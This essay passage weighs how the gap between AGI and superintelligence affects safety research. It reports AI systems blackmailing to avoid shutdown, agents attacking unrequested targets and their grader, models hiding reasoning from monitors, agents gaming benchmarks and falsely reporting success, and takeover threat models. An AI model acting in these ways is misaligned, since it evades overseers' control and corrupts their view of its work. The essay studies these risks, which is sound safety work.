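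The effect of a long interval on safety progress therefore depends on why it is long. If capability research is slow because it is hard, companies will be tempted to put more people on it. An agreement that limits capability research would instead free people and compute for safety work. The AI Futures Project proposed such an agreement in July 2026. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it as a verified deal between the United States and China that would put off superintelligence until around 2040. Frontier training centers would also have to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, so that safety researchers everywhere could build on them. Published training methods would help capability researchers too, so this part of the plan depends on the limits holding.

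An agreement could also be too strict to help much. Carlsmith notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the most extreme proposals would stop basically all AI development, which would make it hard to do the alignment research that a pause is usually meant to allow time for. He would allow research on real AI systems to continue, including research that AI systems do themselves. Any such exception makes the agreement harder to write, because safety research can also make AI more capable.

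### Whether more workers can replace more time

If developers do spend the interval on safety, many researchers, human or AI, might achieve as much in a short interval as a few would in a long one, provided the research can be divided into separate jobs. Some research has to happen in sequence, because nobody can start on the next problem until someone has solved the last one.

*A note about differential technological development* gives a toy model in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of these among themselves, so 180 people would finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four strands that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI were 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years would be fatal, even if doing so somehow completed the 900 divisible person-years immediately, because the four strands would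 still need one more year than remained.

*Economic growth and parallelization of work* examines a related argument about the economy as a whole, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He thinks insights build on one another more in safety research than in AI research generally, so safety gains less from extra workers. He also thinks raw computing power helps people build unsafe AI more than safe AI. On this view, faster economic growth is probably bad news, because it shortens the time available for safety work more than it speeds up that work.

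People disagree about how much of safety research has to be done in sequence. The essay with the toy model classes observing how AI systems behave as work that can be divided among researchers, and finding the right concepts for thinking about minds as sequential work. One commenter objected that the sequential examples all came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. The reply was that alignment had not yet become engineering, because nobody knew what solving it would involve even in principle. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) takes a middle position and assumes that 20 times the compute for safety makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast.

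The case for a longer interval is stronger if some safety research needs elapsed time, because money and AI labor cannot fully replace the missing months. But the case weakens if the research takes much longer than the interval. If a project takes 25 years, extending the interval from one year to five would still leave it unfinished, unless researchers started long before AGI. Yudkowsky and his coauthor Nate Soares would use a pause to make people more intelligent, because they think today's researchers are not smart enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains, so anyone who thinks it is the only way to solve alignment will see little value in two extra years.

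Nobody knows how long the safety research will take, so no interval is certain to be long enough, but a longer one gives researchers a better chance of finishing. For example, if the research were equally likely to take any length of time from zero to 20 years after AGI, researchers would have about a 1 percent chance of finishing within three months and a 50 percent chance of finishing within ten years.

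Researchers have a reason to start early even if they are sure the takeoff will be slow, because some discoveries have to be made in sequence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to produce so much safety work that present efforts would add very little by comparison. That holds for work that can be divided among many people. But when each discovery depends on the last, starting a year earlier can mean finishing a year earlier, even if thousands of people join later. The results then have to reach every developer with enough compute to build a dangerous system, and persuading them can take years too. Geologists took decades to accept plate tectonics, though mathematicians may accept a proof within months.

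The formula's assumption that research simply adds up is also open to doubt. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts that view with one in which AI systems do the work and people direct it. Progress is then limited by how well people can oversee the AI, so a large increase in AI labor achieves little if nobody has time to check the work. Extra months would still matter, because they would give people more time for oversight.

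### Whether the knowledge still applies

Many discoveries will not stay useful, though everything so far assumes that they do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it is often hard to tell whether results from a weaker system hold for a stronger one. Researchers expect most current alignment techniques to work only up to some level of capability, and they expect the same of AI control, a set of methods for getting useful work safely out of an AI that may be misaligned.

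Suppose that half of what researchers know stops applying each time a new generation of AI arrives, including superintelligence. The rest of the invented example is unchanged, so the risk starts at 40 percent and each month's worth of applicable knowledge removes 5 percent of the remaining risk. Five years of research can then have very different results.

| How researchers spend the five years | Months' worth of knowledge that applies to superintelligence | Risk |
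|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes out of date | 60 | 2% |
| One system for all five years | 30 | 9% |
| Five systems, one year each | about 12 | 22% |
| Ten systems, six months each | about 6 | 29% |

Five years of work spread over ten systems leave the world no safer than six months of work would if nothing went out of date. Lengthening the interval by adding more six-month generations would not help, because researchers would gain six months' worth of knowledge with each system and lose half of their total at the next release. They would never carry more than six months' worth forward. More time with each system would help, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a race takes that time away.

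The table probably overstates the progress from studying a single system for five years, since researchers would learn less from it in the fifth year than in the first. The loss also need not be half every time, and presumably depends on how different the new system is. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* favors gradual progress partly because developers could use each generation to help make the next one safe. A sudden jump could produce AI beyond anything researchers had prepared for.

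For other problems, nobody can say in advance what will carry over to smarter AI. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal, one of its writers agreed that it might be very difficult to make AI systems good enough at philosophy. The plan relies largely on many people having access to roughly human-level AI for many years and "(hopefully)" making progress. An agreement could secure those years, but it could not ensure that anyone would find a solution, or that a solution found with human-level AI would work for smarter systems.

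### Who does the research

The speed of takeoff may also change who works on safety, which AI safety researchers debated in 2022. One side argued that if takeoff is sudden, the danger will never become much more obvious, so people who already fear an AI takeover will do most of the alignment research. If takeoff is gradual, weaker systems will misbehave first, in ways that annoy customers and cost money, and companies will pay large numbers of engineers to fix the problems. Researchers who expect a gradual takeoff should therefore look for problems that industry will neglect.

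This claim is more specific than Cotton-Barratt and Ord's prediction that concern would spread. Engineers who want a product to work will choose different problems from researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe. Some people objected that companies mostly fix what customers can see. A social network has a reason to change what its feed promotes if users complain about clickbait, but not if the feed harms people in ways they never trace back to it. Developers who train an AI on people's approval may likewise teach it to hide its faults, and then the danger would be no more obvious after a slow takeoff than after a fast one.

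Other fixes may be real but too narrow. A self-driving car company could make a thousand separate corrections, such as having the car give more weight to street signs, without learning anything that would help control a superintelligence. So a gradual takeoff could multiply the number of people working on safety while increasing useful knowledge by much less.

Still, developers would find it difficult to hide every fault in products that hundreds of millions of people use. Users may notice that an assistant flatters them or cuts corners, and small accidents would persuade some people who had not been persuaded by arguments. How much a longer interval adds to safety progress will depend partly on whether the early failures, which do little harm, resemble the later ones that would be catastrophic.

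## Whether safety research speeds up once AGI exists

Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems to learn how it might fail. Bostrom expects this to hold them back, because they will not yet know which algorithms and architectures make AGI possible and can test only part of what they propose. Once AGI exists, they can run the real system under controlled conditions, look for failures, and have it help with the research. He predicts a burst of progress, which he calls a safety windfall, followed by a long slowdown as researchers use up their best ideas.

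### The size of the windfall

Bostrom calls the time before AGI Phase 1, and any delay between AGI and its large-scale deployment Phase 2. He splits Phase 2 into four parts:

- **Phase 2a** lasts weeks to months. Researchers can now shape the system itself, build in oversight, and raise its capabilities slowly while looking for failures.
- **Phase 2b** lasts about a year. The most obvious problems are gone, but working on the real system still helps a great deal.
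- **Phase 2c** lasts several years. The remaining problems are hard enough to cancel out the advantage of having the system, so progress falls back to roughly its pre-AGI rate.
- **Phase 2d** has no end. Only fundamental research and new architectures are left, and progress is very slow.

Each phase has a rate g, the share of the remaining risk that a year of work removes. A phase lasting t years multiplies the risk by (1 − g)^t. In phase 2a, Bostrom sets g at 70 percent and t at 0.3 years, which multiplies the risk by 0.3^0.3 and leaves about 70 percent of it. The table applies his rates to an AGI that would carry a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if developers launched it immediately.

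| Phase | Length | Remaining risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 28% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 21% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 16% or 12% |
| 2d, first ten years | 10 years | 2% | 13% or 10% |

Before AGI, safety research also removes 5 or 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. At those rates, researchers would need between 6 and 13 years to make as much progress as they make in the first 16 months after AGI. Research removes about 9.5 percent of the remaining risk per month in phase 2a, compared with less than 1 percent per month before AGI.

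Bostrom chose these numbers to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured the real ones. His general picture could be right even if the numbers are wrong, but it depends on several premises, any one of which could be false. The burst of progress requires researchers to have the system that matters and be able to learn from it. The later decline assumes that they solve the easy problems first. The burst also makes superintelligence safer only if the AGI they study is similar enough to the systems that come after it.

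That last premise is easy to miss because Bostrom draws no sharp line between AGI and superintelligence. In his model, the danger comes from a single launch, and developers launch the same system that researchers have been studying. If superintelligence is a different system, some of the windfall may not apply to it. If half of what researchers learn in the first 16 months stops applying, as in the earlier example of knowledge going out of date, the risk falls from 40 percent to 29 percent instead of 21 percent.

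### Having the system at hand

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that researchers can already learn a great deal from today's models. He thinks slowing down in 2023, when people were first calling for it, would have made little sense because nobody had a good answer for how they would use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, manipulation or hacking. He likens studying alignment risks in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

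By September 2026 the models could do all of these things. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. The July agents did little economic damage, however, so people could investigate what had gone wrong and can try to prevent it. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

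Bostrom also worries that if a pause comes too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to try again when it would help. One commenter on Bostrom's paper granted that this might have been true of a pause in 2023, but thought it unlikely for one in 2026.

Still, the two men expect the burst of safety progress at different times. At Bostrom's pre-AGI rates, two extra years of research would remove only 10 to 19 percent of the risk. Starting from the arrival of AGI, one year would remove 43 percent and two years about half. So a year or two before AGI would "greatly reduce" the risk only if today's models already offer much of what Bostrom expects from AGI. That is possible, and it will seem natural to anyone who agrees with the OpenAI leaders who think AGI has arrived. But if researchers are already making the easy gains, fewer will be left when a more capable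 system appears. The gains would then be spread over several years instead of coming in a burst at AGI.

Developers can also have a system without understanding it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers have had full access to their own models for years and still cannot stop users from getting answers the models are supposed to refuse. Reasoning models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts.

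More capable models may be harder to study in some ways. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers who rely on written reasoning would learn less from the newer models.

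Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working to remedy this by inspecting a model's internal activations directly. The team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks and toward research it expects to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. If superintelligence came three months after AGI, much of the work begun when AGI arrived would be finished too late. Researchers would need the right tools ready beforehand to benefit from phase 2a.

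### A year or two, or many years

The AI Futures Project thinks a year or two is far too little time to learn, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for AI companies' plans to have AI speed up the safety research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls those plans "nebulous" and writes that getting the risk "very small" will take many years of slowdown.

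Part of the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. Amodei claimed in September that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Cutting it from 40 percent to 20 would fit that claim, but would not make the risk very small. On Bostrom's curve, that cut takes about two years, but getting from 40 percent to 5 takes 51 to 64 years, and getting to 1 percent takes 130 to 145. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's rates and still agree with the AI Futures Project that many years are necessary.

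Those very long times come almost entirely from phase 2d, whose rate of 2 percent a year is a guess about research nobody has done yet. The gains may not run out in the way Bostrom expects. People tend to solve the easy problems first when they work on one unchanging system, but a new scientific idea could make several hard problems easy at once, and AI that is better at research could raise the rate later.

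A new generation of AI might also bring another period of rapid safety progress, since researchers would again have a system they had never been able to study. In that case, a short time with each generation would provide much of the benefit. At Bostrom's rates, 3.6 months with a new system removes 30 percent of the risk, and a full year removes 43 percent. But each new system would bring its own dangers, and the hard problems left over from the previous one might get harder.

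*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes measures that would provide much less than a year of extra time. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an official agency could lengthen, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by three and a half to five months. The estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day period, which by the same modeling would delay the two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks if the company kept it up throughout takeoff. If phase 2a is real, even a few extra months could be worth having, but they would help little if the work takes many years.

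### Failures that appear too late

Yudkowsky and Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for an international ban on superintelligence, have a more basic objection. They think the most important failures will appear only in systems so powerful that people would not survive those failures. If they are right, researchers could spend years working with an AGI, fix every problem they find, and still be unprepared for its successors.

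Scher and colleagues, who work with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use this argument to support a halt that might last decades. They expect alignment problems to be far harder at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a mistake. Their proposed agreement would stop development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. Bostrom wants developers to reach AGI and then consider a pause, because he expects safety research to be most productive then. Scher and colleagues would forgo that gain in productivity because an AGI able to automate research could lead to a rapid and uncontrollable rise in capability.

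The institute's researchers also doubt that AI will stay near human level for long. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the example of Go. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. If general AI followed the same pattern, researchers would have almost no time to study a system of roughly human ability. Go is a narrow game with clear rules and a result that is known immediately, so it may be a poor guide to how fast AI will improve at everything else.

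In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI that went rogue in it would have a real chance of succeeding. Researchers can repeatedly test how an AI behaves on safe inputs, but they cannot safely do the same on dangerous ones, because a failed test might be catastrophic. They could stage a fake opportunity for the AI to seize power, but a capable AI might recognize it as a test. Carlsmith still thinks there may be a way to get good behavior on dangerous inputs, starting with AI that reliably follows instructions on safe ones.

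One answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is to take small steps, which narrows the gap between tested and untested systems. In Bostrom's phase 2a, researchers raise the system's capabilities slowly and look for failures, so each version is only a little more capable than one they have already studied. Some serious faults might then appear in a weak form first, as the July attack did. But at some step the AI becomes capable of taking over. If it has behaved well only because it had no chance of winning, the earlier steps may not reveal that.

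Some people who think well of current models share this worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) considers most of today's language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Good results on current models would therefore not settle the dispute, because people on both sides already expect some.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that the dispute will end in time. In an October essay for TIME, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (Irving, 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, without claiming precision. He gives this figure because several of the most basic debates about AI safety are unresolved, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late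 to change course. He thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he wants a pause now.

Irving's argument allows that researchers might make an AGI much safer and still disagree about whether the next system will kill everyone. He lists four skills an AI would need to do so, including the ability to conceal its thoughts from people. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he says this ability is increasingly common in the most capable models. As AI gets better at concealment, clean test results will become less persuasive.

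Bostrom's own model of safety testing gives Irving some support. In it, researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that a system fails a test equals its risk at the time. At the rates he assumes, they run only two tests in the first 16 months. An AGI that started with a 50 percent risk would be at 40 percent for the first test and 32 percent for the second, so it would pass both 41 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for one that started at 5 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would still think, after two passes, that there was about a 30 percent chance they had the more dangerous one. Real tests could be much more informative, or less so if the AI can tell when people are testing it.

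### Evidence on what carries over

No one can yet check whether lessons from AGI apply to superintelligence, but researchers can check whether training that improves a model's behavior in one situation also improves it in others. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, is one of the most detailed studies of this. It followed an earlier finding that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Older models behaved this way in as many as 96 percent of cases.

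CalcSnippets' *Anthropic Says It Taught Claude Why Misalignment Is Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model on examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to the test cases reduced misbehavior only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried training material that looked much less like the test. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI has nothing to gain by behaving badly. Three million tokens (pieces of words) of this advice improved the model's behavior as much as 84 million tokens of test-like examples, which raised scores on that test without improving results on separate audits. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about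 Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the material was unrelated to the test.

The improvements also lasted through further training. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a small Claude model, some better aligned than others, and the better-aligned versions still scored better on all three of the team's measures. This is encouraging for the windfall, because developers will keep training an AGI after making it safer.

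Newer Claude models get a perfect score on the original test, so it can no longer measure whether they are improving. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other problems found since, including frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling data and coaching whistleblowers. A developer that had fixed only the blackmail would have been wrong to conclude that its models were safe.

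By December, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic than the May study might suggest. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible because some kinds of training generalize surprisingly well while many do not. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will.

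In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them alignment training. Two models that received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had read. The same alignment training can therefore lead to different behavior in new situations, and researchers who know only what that training was may predict the behavior wrongly. Developers can also influence the result by choosing the documents.

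The windfall requires transfer between models as well as between situations. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) offer some direct evidence of transfer between models in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had worked on.

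That is a real success, but over a fairly small increase in scale. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20 percent automation to full automation would take a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. Model size and effective compute are different measures, but a 4.7-fold increase in model size is still modest by comparison. Chen and colleagues also chose faults that public benchmarks could already measure, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about faults that nobody will be able to measure until it is too late.

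## Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research

Three months could be long enough for a great deal of safety research if AI systems do most of it. Anthropic argues similarly for automating alignment research, saying that safety research needs AI's help to keep pace now that AI is beginning to build itself. Whether safety research can keep pace with capability research depends on how much AI speeds up each.

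### The ratio of the two speed-ups

Suppose that going from AGI to superintelligence takes ten years of capability research at the pace people managed without AI. If AI makes capability research c times as fast and safety research s times as fast, the interval lasts 10/c years. The safety work done in that time, in years' worth at the old pace, is

W = 10 × s/c

The speed-ups in this table are invented.

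| Capability research | Safety research | Interval | Safety work done, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10× | 10× | 1 year | 10 years |
| 10× | 2× | 1 year | 2 years |
| 40× | 40× | 3 months | 10 years |
| 40× | 2× | 3 months | 6 months |

If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, a three-month interval allows as much safety research as a ten-year one, although parliaments still have only three months to act. But if safety research stays at double speed, perhaps because people have to check the results, the shortfall grows as the interval shortens. For example, raising the capability multiplier from 10 to 40 cuts the interval from one year to three months, and the safety research done in it from two years' worth to six months' worth.

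The amount of safety research a delay adds depends only on s, the speedup in safety research. Extending the three-month interval to a year would add the equivalent of 30 years of safety work at the old speed if safety research runs 40 times as fast, and 18 months if it runs twice as fast. A month of delay therefore adds the most research when safety has kept pace with capabilities, which is also when the delay is least needed.

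METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is an estimate of c, the speedup in capability research. There is little data on s, the speedup in safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams. It suggests that safety research may be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide their misbehavior.

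In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how much it could matter if AI speeds up capability research but not safety research. The model follows a company for 18 months, from an Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. Compute doubles every six months, and by the end capability research is ten times as fast for the same compute, but safety researchers learn no more per month than they did at the start. Under Gan's formulas, the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half takes less than three. Safety researchers therefore learn about five times as much during the first half as during the second, although three quarters of the danger comes in the second.

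The tenfold figure is an assumption, but if it is roughly right, a company cannot easily solve the problem by giving safety research more compute. In the model, doubling safety's share of compute from 5 percent to 10 speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

### The safety tax

Cotton-Barratt, who favored a slow takeoff in 2014, has also described the problem in terms of a safety tax, the amount that people have to invest in safety to stay safe with a technology of a given power. Progress in most technologies, such as solar panels, does little to change people's ability to make that investment, but progress in AI might increase it, because AI might do research and help people agree on treaties.

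Suppose that staying safe takes one unit of useful safety work for every four units of capability work. If AI helps both equally, a company can stay safe by spending 20 percent of its research budget on safety. If AI makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research only twice as productive, the company has to spend 56 percent. If the multipliers are reversed, 5 percent is enough.

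Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak during mild to moderate superintelligence. He thinks early AGI would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe because it would be only about as smart as people. It would struggle to build a power base, or to run a secret laboratory that could compete with the leading companies, since that takes so much compute. It could try to hide inside one of those companies and steer its work, but the company would be looking for this and could shut the AI down if it noticed.

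He expects safety to require less extra effort by the time strong superintelligence arrives, because somewhat weaker systems will have worked out much of the theory and developers will have had a lot of practice aligning dangerous AI. He also expects it to be clearer which technical approaches are dangerous, making it easier for countries and companies to agree to accept a high safety tax where one is needed. In the middle period, AI is already powerful enough to do enormous harm, but the methods for making it safe are still immature.

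Automation is also likely to be most uneven in the middle period, when AI might be superhuman at some kinds of research and mediocre at others. Before then, automation advances at human speed in every field, so no field can get very far ahead. Later, AI can automate nearly everything, and the speed of each field depends mainly on how much compute people give it.

Cotton-Barratt expects that unevenness to favor capability research, though he acknowledges that it could favor safety research. He reasons that good metrics are easier to design for capabilities, and that safety research may require philosophical skill to recognize which directions are safe. He suspects that safety research's disadvantage will fade, since an AI that understands a field deeply enough can judge work in it without a simple metric. One reader was less hopeful about philosophical skill, and gave only a 30 to 40 percent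 chance that a superintelligence would have enough of it by default, even if it was trying to do what people wanted.

Cotton-Barratt is not very confident about these claims. It is harder to believe that the tax on early AGI is low since the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, although the limited damage fits his view that early failures would probably stop short of catastrophe. The tax may also stay high after its peak, rather than fall as he suggests, if AI does not do good safety research during the most dangerous period.

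### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) treats the problem as a competition between two feedback loops. The capability loop is recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already handle safely to help them handle the next generation, which can then do more of this work.

Alignment research is only part of the safety loop. AI could also forecast how dangerous the next system will be, strengthen the world's software against attack, or help countries negotiate and verify an agreement to slow down. So people might stay safe by learning to handle new capabilities as fast as they appear, or by holding capabilities back until people can handle them. But holding capabilities back would also limit the safety loop to the AI that already exists.

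Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot yet take over, given the precautions around it. If people can manage only a limited delay, this may be a good time for it. Bostrom's argument from the safety windfall points to a similar period. But the sweet spot might not exist, because any AI able to help that much might also be able to take over. Or the capability loop might carry developers through it before they can use it. Carlsmith also admits that a plan to race to the brink and brake at the last second raises doubts about whether anyone will brake. Slowing down earlier might make it easier to slow down again, because people would have practice.

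John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that each developer has its own frontier and its own limit on what it can handle safely, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. One company's safety loop could work perfectly while another company builds something it cannot control. Carlsmith replied that he knew about such complications and had left them out for simplicity.

Carlsmith's companion essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), considers what the safety loop would need to keep up. Its milestone is an AI that can safely do all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building this AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could eventually build the superintelligence on their own, they could build the automated researcher first and have it help.

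Developers would have to tell good alignment research from bad. They would also need AI that is not scheming, meaning covertly working against them to gain power, or a way to get good research from AI that is scheming. Finally, they would have to commit enough time, data, staff and compute. Carlsmith considers this last requirement extremely serious and has no clever answer to the possibility that companies won't meet it. Gan cites a week in 2026 when safety took up about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute.

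Carlsmith also worries that AI will become good at capability research well before it becomes good at safety research. On Gan's path, if AI learned to do safety research only at the halfway point of the capability gain, people would have less than three months to benefit from that research.

Some people think developers must solve alignment before they can trust AI to help with it. Yudkowsky and Soares think people will first have to become more intelligent. Carlsmith accepts that long pauses might be necessary, but thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI's help before anyone has seriously tried to use it.

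### What automated researchers have done

Anthropic has begun trying to automate safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the agents must find a way to train a stronger model well using those labels. A method scores 0 if the stronger model does no better than the weak model, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

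Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in compute and model usage. They progressed faster when each agent was told to start from a different research direction. Without that instruction, they crowded into a few approaches.

Some of the agents' ideas did not carry over to other tasks or models. The agents had worked on judging which chat answers people would prefer. When Wen and colleagues applied two of the ideas to mathematics and code, the best one worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried a high-scoring idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it improved the result by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect that they had not drawn the right information out of the larger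 model, so the idea may still be sound.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, and on the coding problems they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They could also find a hidden label by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score went up. When the researchers blocked one trick, the agents found others. Since the agents could submit as often as they liked, they were partly practicing on the test, and 0.97 probably overstates how good their best method was.

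Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten known faults in AI models, also compared the agents with 28 outside experts who had experience in AI safety research. The experts had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they worked on seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, which took the agents an average of 6.4 hours of trial and error. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, compared with $150 an hour for a person. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

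The comparison favored the agents because they could try a method, see its score and try again, while the experts never got to revise their ideas. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They propose that people design the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

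In another experiment, a small version of the safety loop, they had Claude Sonnet 5 correct ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one brought the early version's alignment score to 65 percent. That solution used only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But the score covers only those ten faults, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the experiment provides little evidence about aligning a much stronger successor.

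None of these experiments measures the ratio of s to c, but they do show that AI can greatly speed up safety research once someone has turned the problem into a score. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from finding and testing ideas to designing good tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents and people doing that kind of work, and found that people still played a pivotal role in creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. Human ideas may therefore be essential to building a test even if they add little once it is built. The agents were also not good enough at pinpointing reward hacks, the tricks by which an AI gets a high score without doing what people wanted.

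The tests in Chen and colleagues' main experiments were fast as well as clear, with each model taking about 30 minutes to train on one chip. Harder faults may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, and researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. In 48 hours, one agent can do at most 96 half-hour runs in a row, or one two-day run. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

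### Work that only looks right

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that even AI that isn't scheming could convince a company that a dangerous system is safe. A capability researcher can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. Safety researchers cannot safely test an AI where it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real danger.

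Bowkis and colleagues think people's judgment on such questions is systematically flawed. If developers train an AI on people's opinions of its research, it will learn to avoid the mistakes people notice and keep making the ones they miss. Current models already produce bad work that looks finished. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. People can catch many of these errors fairly easily today, but this may get harder as the research gets more complicated.

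Correct studies can also lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose ten studies each have a 30 percent chance of failing to detect that a model is scheming. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten share an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and all would miss the scheming if it were false, the chance is at least 10 percent. AI researchers that are copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce more studies than anyone has time to compare.

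*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds that capability researchers may need only one success to show that a system can do something, while safety researchers need to show what it won't do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. After 3,000 independent tests without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Getting below one in a million would take about three million such tests. AI could run them easily, but only in harmless situations.

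Carlsmith also sees checking as a serious obstacle, but he thinks some kinds of safety research are much easier to check than others. Some of it aims to improve a measurable number, such as how often a model flatters its users. Much of the rest is like biology or physics, where there is no single score but researchers can run experiments to see whether an explanation predicts the results. People have a good record of judging that kind of work, but a much weaker one with what he calls conceptual research, where, as in philosophy, they can do little except think about it. He would automate the experimental research first, then use it to find better ways of checking the conceptual research.

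Bad AI work can slow capability research too. An AI that cheats on its tests may recommend a training method that does not work, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem. Until they do, both multipliers will be lower. But while a company can start again after a failed training run, a mistaken safety assessment could lead it to release an AI that it can't stop. Companies might also fix the problem only where it holds back capability research, and address the harder cases too late.

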